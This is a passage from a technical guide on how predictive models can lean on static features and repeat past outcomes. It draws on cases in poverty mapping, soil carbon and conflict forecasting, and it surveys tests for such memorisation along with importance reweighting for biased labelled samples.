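Sharma, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *KidSat*, built a benchmark from 33,608 images of 19 countries in eastern and southern Africa. The models predict the percentage of children in each area who are severely deprived, for example because they have no safe water or have never been to school. One test holds out a fifth of the survey locations at a time. The other trains on surveys up to 2019 and predicts those from 2020 to 2022. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the models:

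| Model | Unseen places | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 29.3 | 31.8 |
| Coordinates only | 24.4 | 56.6 |
| DINOv2 with Landsat images | 22.6 | 27.0 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 20.4 | 25.7 |
| DINOv2 with Sentinel-2 images | 20.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 18.4 | 28.6 |

One model was DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, fine-tuned (trained further) on the survey answers using images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which are more detailed than Landsat images. It had the lowest error for unseen places, 37% below that of always predicting the average. For later years, its error was only 10% below that baseline, and the same network without fine-tuning did better.

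Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models overfitted the historical data. This fits the Sentinel-2 results, but fine-tuning helped in both tests with Landsat images. The length of each satellite's record may explain the difference. Landsat images cover the whole period since 1997, while Sentinel-2 began collecting data in 2015, so its training images span less than five years. A network trained on so short a period has little chance to learn what rising or falling poverty looks like in satellite images.

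The model that uses only coordinates is the purest case of static covariates. It beat the average across places but failed badly across time, which the researchers attributed to its inability to predict change. But its average error across time was 56.6 points, and a constant guess of 50% is never wrong by more than 50 points. This suggests that something else also went wrong, perhaps because some later surveys covered areas far from any earlier one.

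The test for later years also used largely new places, because these surveys seldom return to the same villages. Even predicting the average did somewhat worse in 2020 to 2022, so part of the extra error is unrelated to what the image models learned.

### Ten years of change in Malawi and Mozambique

A census covers the same places each time, which allows a direct test of change. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) uses two censuses each from Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017). The outcome is an index of household wealth based on building materials and possessions such as radios and bicycles. The paper compares its own model, Tempov, with eight others, including image networks and a tree-based method.

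Tempov's average $R^2$ for the level of wealth was 0.87 and 0.85 in the two Malawian censuses, and 0.74 and 0.73 in the Mozambican ones. For the change over the decade, it was 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique. The other models did much worse on change than on levels, and their predictions of change were often close to random. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is "perhaps due to overfitting to static geographic priors".

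The "perhaps" is appropriate because, by the formula above, a model with a respectable score in each year can score zero for change just because its errors in the two years are unrelated. To distinguish the two explanations, one could check whether the other models' predictions barely changed between the censuses or changed a lot in the wrong places.

Tempov's training may have helped by reducing the second problem. Before it saw any wealth data, the researchers trained it on three million pairs of images of the same place in different seasons of one year, so that it would represent both images in the same way. A field that is dry in one image and green in the other should then no longer look like a change in wealth. In the formula, this would make the errors smaller or more alike in the two years, so that more of them cancel. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because Tempov differs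 from the other models in several ways.

The high scores for change also required full census labels from both years. When Zheng and colleagues used all the recent labels but only 5% of the older ones, the $R^2$ was 0.62 in Malawi and 0.51 in Mozambique for the older level of wealth, but only 0.31 and 0.29 for change. The competing models scored even lower. With 5% of the labels from each year, several of their scores dropped close to zero.

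Zheng and colleagues also report how well the old census predicts the new one, which amounts to a persistence baseline. The $R^2$ was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. If an outcome's average and spread stay the same, this baseline has an $R^2$ of $2r - 1$, where $r$ is again the correlation between the two dates. A score of −0.71 would then imply a correlation of only about 0.15 between places' wealth in 2007 and 2017. That is hard to believe, so the wealth index probably shifted across the whole country. A map of relative wealth could still be useful after such a shift, but using the old figures as current estimates would be less accurate than giving every place the new average.

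### Soil carbon in Argentina

Soil scientists explicitly distinguish between static and dynamic covariates. Heuvelink, Angelini and colleagues (2020), in *Space-time machine learning for modelling soil organic carbon change*, mapped the carbon in the top 30 centimetres of Argentina's soil for every year from 1982 to 2017. They trained a random forest on more than 5,000 measurements with 35 covariates. Most were static and, as the researchers note, could explain only how carbon differs from place to place. To predict change over time, the model relied on a satellite index of green vegetation, which they smoothed so that earlier years also influenced the prediction.

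The model explained 45% of the variation in the measurements. That figure pools all places and years, so it could come entirely from differences between places. The predicted maps kept much the same pattern throughout, and the predicted national average fell about 3%, from 2.55 to 2.48 kilograms of carbon per square metre. The typical error for a single measurement was 2.04 kilograms, almost 30 times that decline. Averaging over the country cancels most of the random error, but it doesn't remove a mistake in how the model estimates carbon from vegetation.

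Soil carbon changes slowly in many places, so the small predicted decline may be accurate and not a sign that the static covariates kept the predictions from changing much. The model also predicted seven times as much variation over time as a standard international accounting method did for 2001 to 2015. Neither fact rules out an effect of the covariates, and testing for one would take repeated measurements at the same sites.

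Rosin, Demattê and colleagues (2026), in *High resolution 4D soil organic carbon stock mapping at farm scale*, have such measurements from a sugarcane farm in Brazil. In 2022 they returned to 119 points that a colleague had sampled in 1997 and measured the carbon again at two depths. It had risen, probably because farmers in the region had stopped burning the fields before harvest. The researchers then trained one model on the 2022 samples alone and another on both years, and had each predict the carbon in 1997 from satellite images taken around that time. The averages are in tonnes per hectare:

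| Depth | Measured, 1997 | Measured, 2022 | Predicted for 1997, trained on 2022 | Predicted for 1997, trained on both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 cm | 27.2 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 27.4 |
| 80–100 cm | 9.7 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 10.4 |

The model trained on 2022 data predicted roughly the carbon levels of 2022, even though it had the older images. Its dynamic covariates helped little because samples from a single year, like the forest data in the river study, show how places differ but not what happens when a place changes. The other model had an easier task because its training data included 1997.

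Despite this failure, the reported $R^2$ hardly differs between the two models. On 42 points sampled only in 1997, it was 0.71 for the model trained on 2022 data and 0.76 for the one trained on data from both years. These values appear to be squared correlations, which ignore a constant error. On average, the first model's predictions were 7.9 tonnes too high and the second's were 3.3 tonnes too high. By the usual definition of $R^2$, the scores would be roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The first model still predicted more carbon at the spots that had more, and more in the topsoil than in the subsoil.

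### Recent violence as a forecast of violence

In the cases so far, repeating the usual outcome was a weakness, but researchers who forecast armed conflict have made a serious argument that recent outcomes are often the best available predictor.

Studies of civil war traditionally explain it by structural covariates that change slowly or not at all, such as a country's wealth, political institutions and ethnic composition. Mueller and Rauh (2016) observe in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* that these variables tend to show where conflict is more likely, but not when a particular country is close to it.

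Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, tested how much structural covariates add to forecasts of deaths from organised violence. They forecast deaths one month ahead, on a logarithmic scale, in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024, and retrained their random forests every year on earlier data only. The version that used deaths in each of the previous six months and the total for the previous year had an average absolute error of 0.572. Adding income per head, population, regime type and ethnic diversity changed the error to 0.571. A version that used the structural covariates without the monthly figures had an error of 0.742.

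Adding structural covariates reduced the error by 0.2%, which is not statistically significant, and leaving out the monthly figures raised it by 30%. The third version's covariates included the previous year's total deaths, which was its most important input, so it was not purely structural. The results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead.

Chadefaux and Schincariol attribute this to the way violence unfolds. An attack provokes retaliation, and armies need time to regroup and resupply, so fighting comes in bursts that last for months. A country's income doesn't indicate whether it is in the middle of such a burst. Their results also suggest why the structural covariates did no harm here. A static covariate that identifies a country helps a model recover that country's usual level of violence, but last month's deaths already provide a more recent measure of the level.

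Forecasting from recent outcomes is not the same as copying them. Chadefaux and Schincariol illustrate the idea with a simple autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the one before:

$$y_t = \rho\, y_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is an unpredictable shock and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The best forecast is $\rho\, y_{t-1}$, a partial return towards normal. If $\rho = 0.6$, this forecast explains 36% of the variance, while copying the last value explains only 20%. The model does predict change, but only towards normal. It forecasts a decline after a month of heavy fighting, and no deaths after a month without any.

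Other studies provide stronger evidence against relying on structural covariates in the short term than in favour of simple models. *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity* (2026) found that simple linear models of past event counts captured most of the linear dependence over time in most of the Middle Eastern countries it covered. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, agree that slow-moving covariates contribute little to short-term forecasts once a model has up-to-date information about violence. But their model, a fairly complex neural network, was substantially more accurate than several alternatives, including an established early-warning system, at horizons of one to twelve months.

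### Outbreaks after ten years of peace

Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths. They acknowledge that this favours forecasts based on recent violence and that their findings may not apply to a country that has been at peace, where every recent death count is zero.

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2019) studied those countries separately. The risk of a new outbreak is above 30% in the quarter after a conflict ends, but below 1% per quarter once a country has been at peace for more than ten years. The paper calls outbreaks after such a long peace "hard" cases. Governments that want to prevent wars need warnings of these cases in particular, because they already know that a country just out of a war is at risk.

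They forecast outbreaks one quarter ahead for 2000 to 2017, using conflict history, the topics covered in 3.8 million newspaper articles, or both. Their random forests predicted either any violence, meaning at least one death in a quarter, or armed conflict, meaning at least 50. These are the AUROCs:

| Inputs | Any violence, all cases | Any violence, hard cases | Armed conflict, all cases | Armed conflict, hard cases |
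|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| News topics | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

For any violence, adding the news to conflict history left the overall score at 0.89, so someone who looked only at that score would have discarded the news. In the hard cases, the news raised the score from 0.42, which is not significantly different from chance, to 0.83. Most outbreaks follow earlier ones, so the overall score obscures this improvement, just as accuracy obscured the missed changes in the restaurant example.

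The forest's trees tend to split on conflict history first and on news topics further down, so the topics can distinguish between countries with similar histories. Some useful signals have no obvious connection with war. For instance, before an outbreak in a peaceful country, the share of news about daily life is almost 30% lower than in other peaceful quarters.

Mueller and Rauh report that standard variables, such as child mortality and political institutions, never improved on the news. These slow-moving variables may still help when a country has had no recent violence. On the smaller set of cases for which they were available, combining them with conflict history reached 0.66 for any violence and 0.75 for armed conflict in the hard cases. Conflict history alone reached 0.42 for any violence, which is well below 0.66, but the two sets of cases differ and there are few hard outbreaks to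 compare.

*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues more broadly that forecasts based on past violence have very limited ability to predict escalation and de-escalation, even in countries already at war. Chadefaux and Schincariol reply to similar objections that a model which follows recent events can at least detect a change as it begins. Their average error over all months can't show whether this is true, because it doesn't separate the months in which violence rose sharply from the rest.

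News does not fully solve the hard cases either. When Mueller and Rauh extended their forecasts to a year ahead and set the threshold to catch between 10% and 50% of hard outbreaks, only about 10% to 20% of the warnings were followed by one. Random warnings would do far worse because these outbreaks are so rare, but a government that acted on every warning would still be responding mostly to false alarms.

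## Which tests show that a model is relying on static covariates?

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by rescoring a model in a different way, and a model's owner can do the same before relying on it. Each test catches only some errors, and only one, which requires new labels, can detect selection on unrecorded information.

### Holding out restaurants, years or both

Suppose the city in the restaurant example has inspected its 400 restaurants once a year for ten years. It can choose its test data in four ways:

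| Test data | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random inspections | Performance on missing inspections of known restaurants |
| All inspections of 80 restaurants | Performance on new restaurants in the same years |
| The last two years | Performance on known restaurants in the future |
| The last two years of 80 restaurants, after training on the first eight years of the other 320 | Performance on new restaurants in the future |

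*mlr3spatiotempcv* (Schratz, Becker and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of what to hold out with satellite images of farmland. A training set may contain 2,000 image cells from only 100 fields, each with a single crop. A random split puts cells from the same field on both sides, so a model can score well by recognising fields whose crop was given in training. The test should hold out whole fields if the model will map other fields nearby, and whole sub-regions if it will map a neighbouring region.

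A model may be relying on static covariates if it scores high on randomly held-out records but much lower on held-out units or areas. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites two global maps whose $R^2$ fell by more than half when researchers held out areas. It fell from 0.46 to 0.19 for the abundance of nematodes, a kind of worm, and from 0.62 to 0.30 for specific leaf area, which is a leaf's area divided by its dry mass. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) compares models with such a gap to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's unintended signals.

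As in the Antarctic study, a large gap doesn't prove memorisation by itself, because unfamiliar units are harder to predict anyway. If removing some variables improves the predictions for new units, that is better evidence.

Holding out later years is the right test for known restaurants, but a model that repeats the status quo can pass it. For example, the lookup table had an AUROC of 0.80 on the next year's inspections. None of the four splits can detect selective labelling, because all the test data come from restaurants that the city chose to inspect.

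When a user tries several models and keeps the one with the best grouped score, that score is no longer a fair test of the chosen model. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend a separate test set for the final evaluation, split off by the same rule as the cross-validation folds.

### Is it too strict to hold out whole areas?

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) argues that holding out whole areas makes a map look less accurate than it is. Most places on a map are near a sampled place, so the model mainly has to fill the gaps between samples. A test that removes all the nearby samples instead measures how well the model extrapolates to distant places.

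They tested this on an existing map of forest biomass covering a large part of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 grid cells as training data, fitted a random forest with 28 covariates, and compared its real error with several estimates. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

Ordinary cross-validation gave nearly unbiased estimates of the error when the cells lay on a regular grid or were scattered at random, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Two methods that hold out areas overestimated the error. The worse of these, which left out every training cell within 350 kilometres of the test cell, overestimated it severely under all three patterns.

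Wadoux and colleagues would prefer to test a map on a new probability sample, in which every place has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The average error on such a sample is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, even if some test places lie next to training places. But this test requires new measurements, which are often too expensive or impossible to collect.

The main reply is that the distances in the test should match those in the intended use. Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*. Their method measures how far each place that needs a prediction is from the nearest training place. It then tests the model on one training place at a time, leaving out just enough of that place's neighbours for the test distances to have the same distribution.

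A faster version divides the data into a fixed number of parts. It tries many groupings of nearby places and keeps the one that minimises

$$W = \int_0^\infty \left| F_{\text{test}}(d) - F_{\text{use}}(d) \right| \, \mathrm{d}d$$

where $F_{\text{test}}(d)$ is the share of test places within distance $d$ of a training place, and $F_{\text{use}}(d)$ is the same share for the places that need predictions. If the training places are scattered evenly, the result is close to ordinary cross-validation. If they are clustered, the method holds out larger areas.

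Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns, running each 100 times. Matching the distances gave reliable estimates when the samples were random, left some areas uncovered, or were clustered. The estimates were too optimistic when all the samples came from one region and the predictions were for another, because no split of the training data could reproduce that. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop the matching method, so this is not an independent test.

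Wadoux and colleagues agree with the other side that a probability sample is the best test and that ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered samples. Several of the researchers who raised the objection returned to that problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022).

The objection also doesn't justify splitting repeated records at random, because each place in the Amazon experiment had only one value and so could not appear in both the training and the test data. If the 600 uninspected restaurants are scattered among the inspected ones, the city should hold out individual restaurants, each with all its records. Holding out whole districts would be too strict, unless the city plans to use the model in a district where it has never inspected a restaurant.

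### Shuffling labels between people

A permutation test from Chaibub Neto and colleagues measures how much of a score a classifier could get just by recognising people. It removes any connection between the features and the illness but leaves the people as recognisable as before:

1. Split the records at random into a training half and a test half, so that nearly everyone has records in both.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people. All of a person's records get the same new diagnosis, in both halves.
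3. Train the classifier on the training half, using the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score its predictions for the test half against the shuffled diagnoses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, keeping the same split.

Shuffling the diagnoses between people makes them unrelated to health, but each person has the same shuffled diagnosis in the training and test halves. A classifier that can't recognise anyone will have an AUROC of about 0.5. If the AUROCs over repeated shuffles centre well above 0.5, the classifier must be recognising people.

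The shuffled scores also serve as a yardstick for the real one:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real diagnoses}}{\text{total number of shuffles}}$$

A small $p$ means the classifier predicts real diagnoses better than arbitrary ones, and so has learned something about the illness. A large $p$ means the test gives no evidence that it has.

In the simulation described earlier, where illness had no effect on the features, the AUROC was 0.89 and $p$ was 0.474. Nearly half of the shuffled sets of diagnoses gave an AUROC at least as high as the real diagnoses did, so the 0.89 was not evidence that the forest had detected the illness.

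The same thing happened with real data from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues selected 11 men with the disease and 11 without it, matched by age, who had each made at least 100 voice recordings. A random forest reached an AUROC of 0.952. With shuffled diagnoses, the median AUROC was 0.954, and $p$ was 0.584. They repeated the test with 30 random splits, and $p$ was never below 0.05.

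The phones had also recorded how participants tapped on the screen. A classifier trained on this data recognised people too, but $p$ was 0.014, so it had also learned something about the disease. When the researchers tested on people left out of training, $p$ was 0.055. They attributed the weaker result to the small number of participants, and the result improved in a larger group of 290.

For the voice data, adding people lowered the AUROC on random splits, although more data usually helps a classifier. The researchers attribute the drop to more people being harder to tell apart. The larger groups also included people with as few as 10 recordings each, which would make those people harder to recognise too.

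*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to two other Parkinson's datasets, and the shuffled scores were well above 0.5 in both. It also cites a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 papers on diagnosis from repeated measurements had split the records at random.

A further test checks whether the median shuffled score is higher than chance alone would produce. It shuffles the features between records, so that people are no longer recognisable, and then repeats the whole procedure. In the simulations this meant 1,000 feature shuffles with 300 label shuffles each, or 300,000 fitted models. A quick approximation treats the AUROC of a useless classifier as normally distributed around 0.5. If there are no ties, its standard deviation is

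$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of ill and healthy records in the test half and $n$ is their sum. With 50 of each, $\phi$ is about 0.058. A median shuffled score of 0.70 would then be 3.4 standard deviations above 0.5, which is strong evidence of recognition. The approximation can miss weak recognition, as it did in a simulation with a median of 0.55, so only a clear positive result settles the matter.

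The shuffled scores show how well the classifier can recognise people when there is nothing else to learn. With real diagnoses, it may rely on recognition less, particularly if the illness has a strong effect. A large $p$ doesn't prove that the classifier has learned nothing about the illness, because when the shuffled scores are already around 0.95, a modest real effect can raise the score only slightly.

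The test also can't distinguish the illness from anything correlated with it. If the ill participants were older, a classifier that recognised age would get a small $p$, which is why the researchers matched the two groups. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) presents a test of whether a specific variable, such as age, is biasing a model's predictions.

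The procedure requires each person to have one fixed label, so the city could not use it unchanged for restaurants that pass one year and fail another. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest restricted permutations, which shuffle only within certain groups, as a possible solution. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* uses them to shuffle people's outcomes within each hospital site. A model trained on the shuffled outcomes can still learn how the sites differ, but not which people within a site had which outcome.

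The city could shuffle each restaurant's results among its own inspections. This would preserve how often the restaurant fails but break the link between each result and that quarter's complaints. If the model predicted the real results no better than the shuffled ones, the test would provide no evidence that it had learned anything beyond each restaurant's usual result. The test would need enough restaurants whose results had changed between inspections. It would also mislead if results drifted over the years, because shuffling would remove the drift along with the effect of complaints.

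### Static features alone, or random codes in their place

A simpler test is to refit the model with only the static features. If this version scores almost as high as the full model on known restaurants, the full model's score is no evidence that it uses complaints or staff turnover. The static version's score on restaurants left out of the training data shows whether static features do more than identify known restaurants. On those left-out restaurants, the lookup table had an AUROC of 0.5, while the model that had learned about old drains had 0.63.

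A near-tie in accuracy on known restaurants is worrying but not conclusive. In the earlier example, a model that found 60% of the changes was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one that found none.

Another useful check is how much the full model's predictions vary over time for the same restaurant. For the hygiene scores in the earlier example, a model that correctly predicted each restaurant's usual score and explained a quarter of the remaining variance would have predictions with a variance of 80 between restaurants and 5 within them. Only about 6% of the variance in its predictions would be within restaurants, so a low share is normal. A share close to zero would mean the model makes status-quo predictions.

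One can check whether the features could identify a unit by counting how many units have a unique combination of static features or, if the features vary, by training a classifier to name the unit. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used the second method on recordings of children's movements, after a classifier meant to detect autism had scored suspiciously well on a random split. The classifiers trained to name the child were right every time. This proves only that identification is possible, so the researchers also ran the permutation test, which confirmed that the autism classifier was recognising individual children.

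Replacing the static features with random codes tests whether the features' meaning matters. Each unit keeps the same code throughout, and the analyst compares models with real features, with codes and with neither. If real features and codes perform equally well on units seen in training, the features help no more than a serial number would. Codes can't help on new units, so real features should do better there than both codes and no static features. If they don't, as with the data on the German wells' surroundings, the model has learned nothing useful about what the features describe.

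A tie on known units shows that the original model could have scored as well by using its features as an identifier, but doesn't prove that it did. Mistakes in preparing the data, like the coding error in the study of the wells, can also distort the test. One set of codes may happen to suit the data, so it helps to draw several.

Removing static features without replacing them can also wrongly suggest that the model doesn't rely on them, because the remaining inputs may identify the unit too. A restaurant's complaints and staff turnover over several years could be as distinctive as its floor plan. With some network designs, researchers can inspect more directly how the model uses static features. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* notes that simply attaching static features to the weather data makes it hard to see what the network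 learns from them. With the input gate described earlier, researchers can compare the gate values of different catchments.

### Comparing restaurants with the same last result

A persistence baseline, which predicts that last year's result will repeat, shows how much of a score comes from outcomes that stay the same. Beating it on total accuracy proves little, so the model should be scored separately on the cases that changed. The evaluation also has to count false alarms on the unchanged cases, because a model that always predicted the opposite of last year's result would get every changed case right.

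One way to include both is to compute the AUROC separately for the restaurants that passed last year and for those that failed. Within each group, the persistence baseline gives every restaurant the same prediction, so its AUROC is 0.5. The lookup table, which scores 0.80 overall, would also score 0.5 in both groups. A model with a high overall score but about 0.5 within each group does no better than chance at predicting which restaurants' results will change.

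A model can score above 0.5 within the groups and still rely on each restaurant's usual result. Some restaurants that fail most years will have passed last year by chance, and a model that identifies them will correctly predict that they fail again. A second baseline should therefore predict each restaurant's usual result. DeMasi and colleagues recommend a comparison of this kind, called user lift, for predictions of mood.

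The comparison requires at least two labels for the same unit. It also covers only restaurants that the city inspected again, and these may have changed less often than the rest.

### Changing one input

Another test is to change one input whose effect is known, hold the others fixed and see how the prediction changes. The city could add ten complaints to each restaurant's file and check whether the estimated risk goes up. In the earlier example, this hardly changed one model's estimate, while the other model's prediction switched from a pass to a fail. More complaints should raise the estimated risk, so a model whose estimate barely changes is probably relying on other inputs.

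The average change in a model's predictions can hide many changes in the wrong direction. In the forest-clearing test, the predicted flow rose on average but fell in 43% of the catchments. The city should therefore count how many restaurants' predictions move in the right direction. It should also train the model several times from different random starting points, because a quirk of one trained model can affect all its predictions.

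An input that should have no effect can be even more useful. A restaurant's licence number doesn't affect its hygiene, although it may reflect the restaurant's age. If swapping the number with one from another restaurant of the same age changes the prediction a lot, the model is probably using it to identify restaurants.

This test works for known and new restaurants and needs no further labels, but it requires outside knowledge of the true effect. Often only the direction of the effect is known, so a model can pass with a response that is far too weak. The altered case, such as a tiny café with hundreds of complaints, may also be unlike any real one. A strange prediction for it may reflect poor extrapolation rather than reliance on static features.

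### Telling labelled cases from unlabelled ones

To look for selective labelling, the city can train a second classifier to predict which restaurants it has inspected. This classifier uses the same features as the original model, and the city knows whether each of the 1,000 restaurants has been inspected. If the inspected and uninspected restaurants have similar features, the AUROC will be about 0.5. A higher AUROC means the two groups differ in their recorded features.

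In the earlier example with hidden vermin, the city inspected 17% of small restaurants and 90% of large ones. If there were 100 of each, a classifier that used only size to predict whether a restaurant was inspected would have an AUROC of 0.87. The city should then be wary of applying a model trained on inspected restaurants to the rest.

The classifier used to detect selection can itself memorise static features. Suppose the city used a lottery to choose which 400 of its 1,000 restaurants to inspect, and has ten quarterly records of features for each restaurant. If the records are split at random between training and test sets, a flexible classifier can identify each restaurant from its static features and predict the inspection label it memorised. Its AUROC could be close to 1 even though the selection was unbiased. On restaurants left out of the training data, its AUROC would be about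 0.5.

A high AUROC doesn't always indicate a problem, because the groups may differ in ways that are unrelated to hygiene. There can also be a problem when the AUROC is low. If 5% of the uninspected restaurants are of a kind the city has never inspected, and the rest match the inspected ones, the AUROC can be at most about 0.53, even though the original model would have no basis for its predictions about that 5%. The city should therefore also look for individual restaurants to which the classifier gives almost no chance of inspection.

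This test cannot detect selection based on unrecorded information. In the vermin example, the inspected small restaurants had vermin far more often than the uninspected ones. If their files are otherwise identical, a classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, and its AUROC will be 0.5.

Only new labels from a random sample, like the probability sample that Wadoux and colleagues recommend, can reveal this kind of selection. The city could inspect 40 randomly chosen small restaurants that it hasn't inspected before. A model trained on the earlier inspections would predict about 20 failures, but the inspectors would find about 3.

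### The distance to the nearest training case

The classifier compares whole groups, but measuring how far each case is from the training data can show which individual cases are too unfamiliar for the model. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) presents a method of this kind for maps. It identifies the "area of applicability", where a model's average error should be about the same as in cross-validation.

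The method first puts all the features on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each feature by a weight $w_j$, the feature's importance in the model. For a random forest, this can be the increase in error when someone shuffles that feature's values. The distance between cases $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \left(x_{aj} - x_{bj}\right)^2}$$

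where $x_{aj}$ is the scaled value of feature $j$ for case $a$. The dissimilarity index of a new case $k$ is its distance from the nearest training case, divided by $\bar{d}$, the average distance between training cases:

$$DI_k = \frac{\min_i d(k,i)}{\bar{d}}$$

Suppose floor area has a weight of 2 and complaints a weight of 1. A café differs from the nearest inspected restaurant by 1 standard deviation in floor area and 0.5 in complaints, so its distance is $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.06$. If the average distance between inspected restaurants is 2.7, its index is $2.06 / 2.7 \approx 0.76$.

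Whether 0.76 is too high depends on the cross-validation. The method computes the same index for every training case, using only training cases from other folds. Meyer and Pebesma set the limit at the 95th percentile of these values. *waywiser* (2023), a software package, describes a later rule that adds 1.5 times the interquartile range to the 75th percentile. Under this rule, if the middle half of the values runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the limit is $0.3 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so the café, at 0.76, is outside the area of applicability.

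Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% limit after 972 simulations on a map of Europe with known true values everywhere. With that limit, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error on average, while the error outside was much larger. In one example with an outcome between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. Disagreement between the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not show where the large errors were.

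The area also depends on how the analyst splits the data, which bears on the dispute about random splits. In another simulation, the training data consisted of 50 clusters of 10 points. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, and holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Both estimates were roughly right, since the true errors inside the corresponding areas were 0.024 and 0.043. But the area for the random split was much smaller, because it included only places very similar to the training points.

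In these simulations, the features determined the outcome almost completely, so most errors came from unfamiliar conditions. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error when the features predict the outcome poorly. Error may also be small for a case outside the area, if the model happens to extrapolate well. They also note that taking the logarithm of a feature can change the area a great deal without affecting a random forest's predictions.

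The index does not detect when a model is just repeating an old result. If the model relies mostly on static features, those features get nearly all the weight in the index. A known restaurant has the same static features next year, so its index will be close to zero even if its complaints have risen from 2 to 12. The prediction would then be classed as familiar. The index also misses selection on unrecorded information, because it uses only recorded features.

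The table lists the kinds of new case and error for which each test is most useful:

| Test | New case | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random split against held-out units | Unit never labelled | Memorised static features |
| Held-out later dates | Labelled unit, later | Loss of accuracy over time |
| Labels shuffled between units | Unit never labelled | Good scores that come from recognising units |
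| Static features only | Both | Little contribution from dynamic features |
| Random codes | Both | Use of static features as an identifier |
| Comparison within groups with the same last result | Labelled unit, later | Status-quo prediction |
| One input changed | Both | Weak or wrong response to change |
| Labelled against unlabelled classifier | Unit never labelled | Selection on recorded features |
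| Distance from training data | Unit never labelled | Lack of similar labelled cases |
| New labels chosen by lottery | Unit never labelled | Selection on recorded or unrecorded information |

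## How does reweighting correct for a biased labelled subset?

If a city inspects mostly large restaurants, a model's score on the inspected ones mainly reflects how well it handles large restaurants. Reweighting makes each inspected small restaurant count for more, so that the labelled cases resemble all the city's restaurants. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, observe that most corrections for biased samples amount to weighting of this kind. The city can use the weights to train a model or to estimate how well a finished model will do.

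### From the labelled cases to the whole city

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the model's loss on a case with features $x$ and outcome $y$, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over the city is

$$E[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Among the labelled restaurants, the features occur with frequency $P(x \mid r=1)$ instead of $P(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by that frequency leaves the sum unchanged:

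$$E[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} P(x \mid r=1)\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{P(x \mid r=1)}\,\ell(x,y)$$

If restaurants with the same features are equally likely to fail whether or not the city inspected them, $P(y \mid x)$ equals $P(y \mid x, r=1)$. The sum is then an average over labelled cases only, with each loss multiplied by a weight:

$$E[\ell] = E\left[w(x)\,\ell \mid r=1\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x \mid r=1)}$$

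This $w(x)$ is the importance weight. By Bayes' rule, $P(x \mid r=1) = P(r=1 \mid x)\,P(x)/P(r=1)$, so the weight is also

$$w(x) = \frac{P(r=1)}{P(r=1 \mid x)}$$

In this form it is an inverse-probability weight, so a restaurant with half the average chance of being inspected gets a weight of 2. Zadrozny (2004) proves in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* that the identity holds for any classifier and any loss.

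### Forty labels for 500 small restaurants

Suppose half of the city's 1,000 restaurants are large and half are small, and that 360 of the 400 labels come from large ones.

| | Share of the city | Share of the labels | Chance of a label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 90% | 72% | 0.556 |
| Small | 50% | 10% | 8% | 5 |

Both formulas give the same weights. For small restaurants, $0.5/0.1$ and $0.4/0.08$ are both 5.

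Suppose a model is wrong about 18 of the 360 large restaurants (5%) and 12 of the 40 small ones (30%). Its error rate on the labelled subset is $30/400$, or 7.5%. The weighted error rate is

$$\frac{18 \times 0.556 + 12 \times 5}{400} = 17.5\%$$

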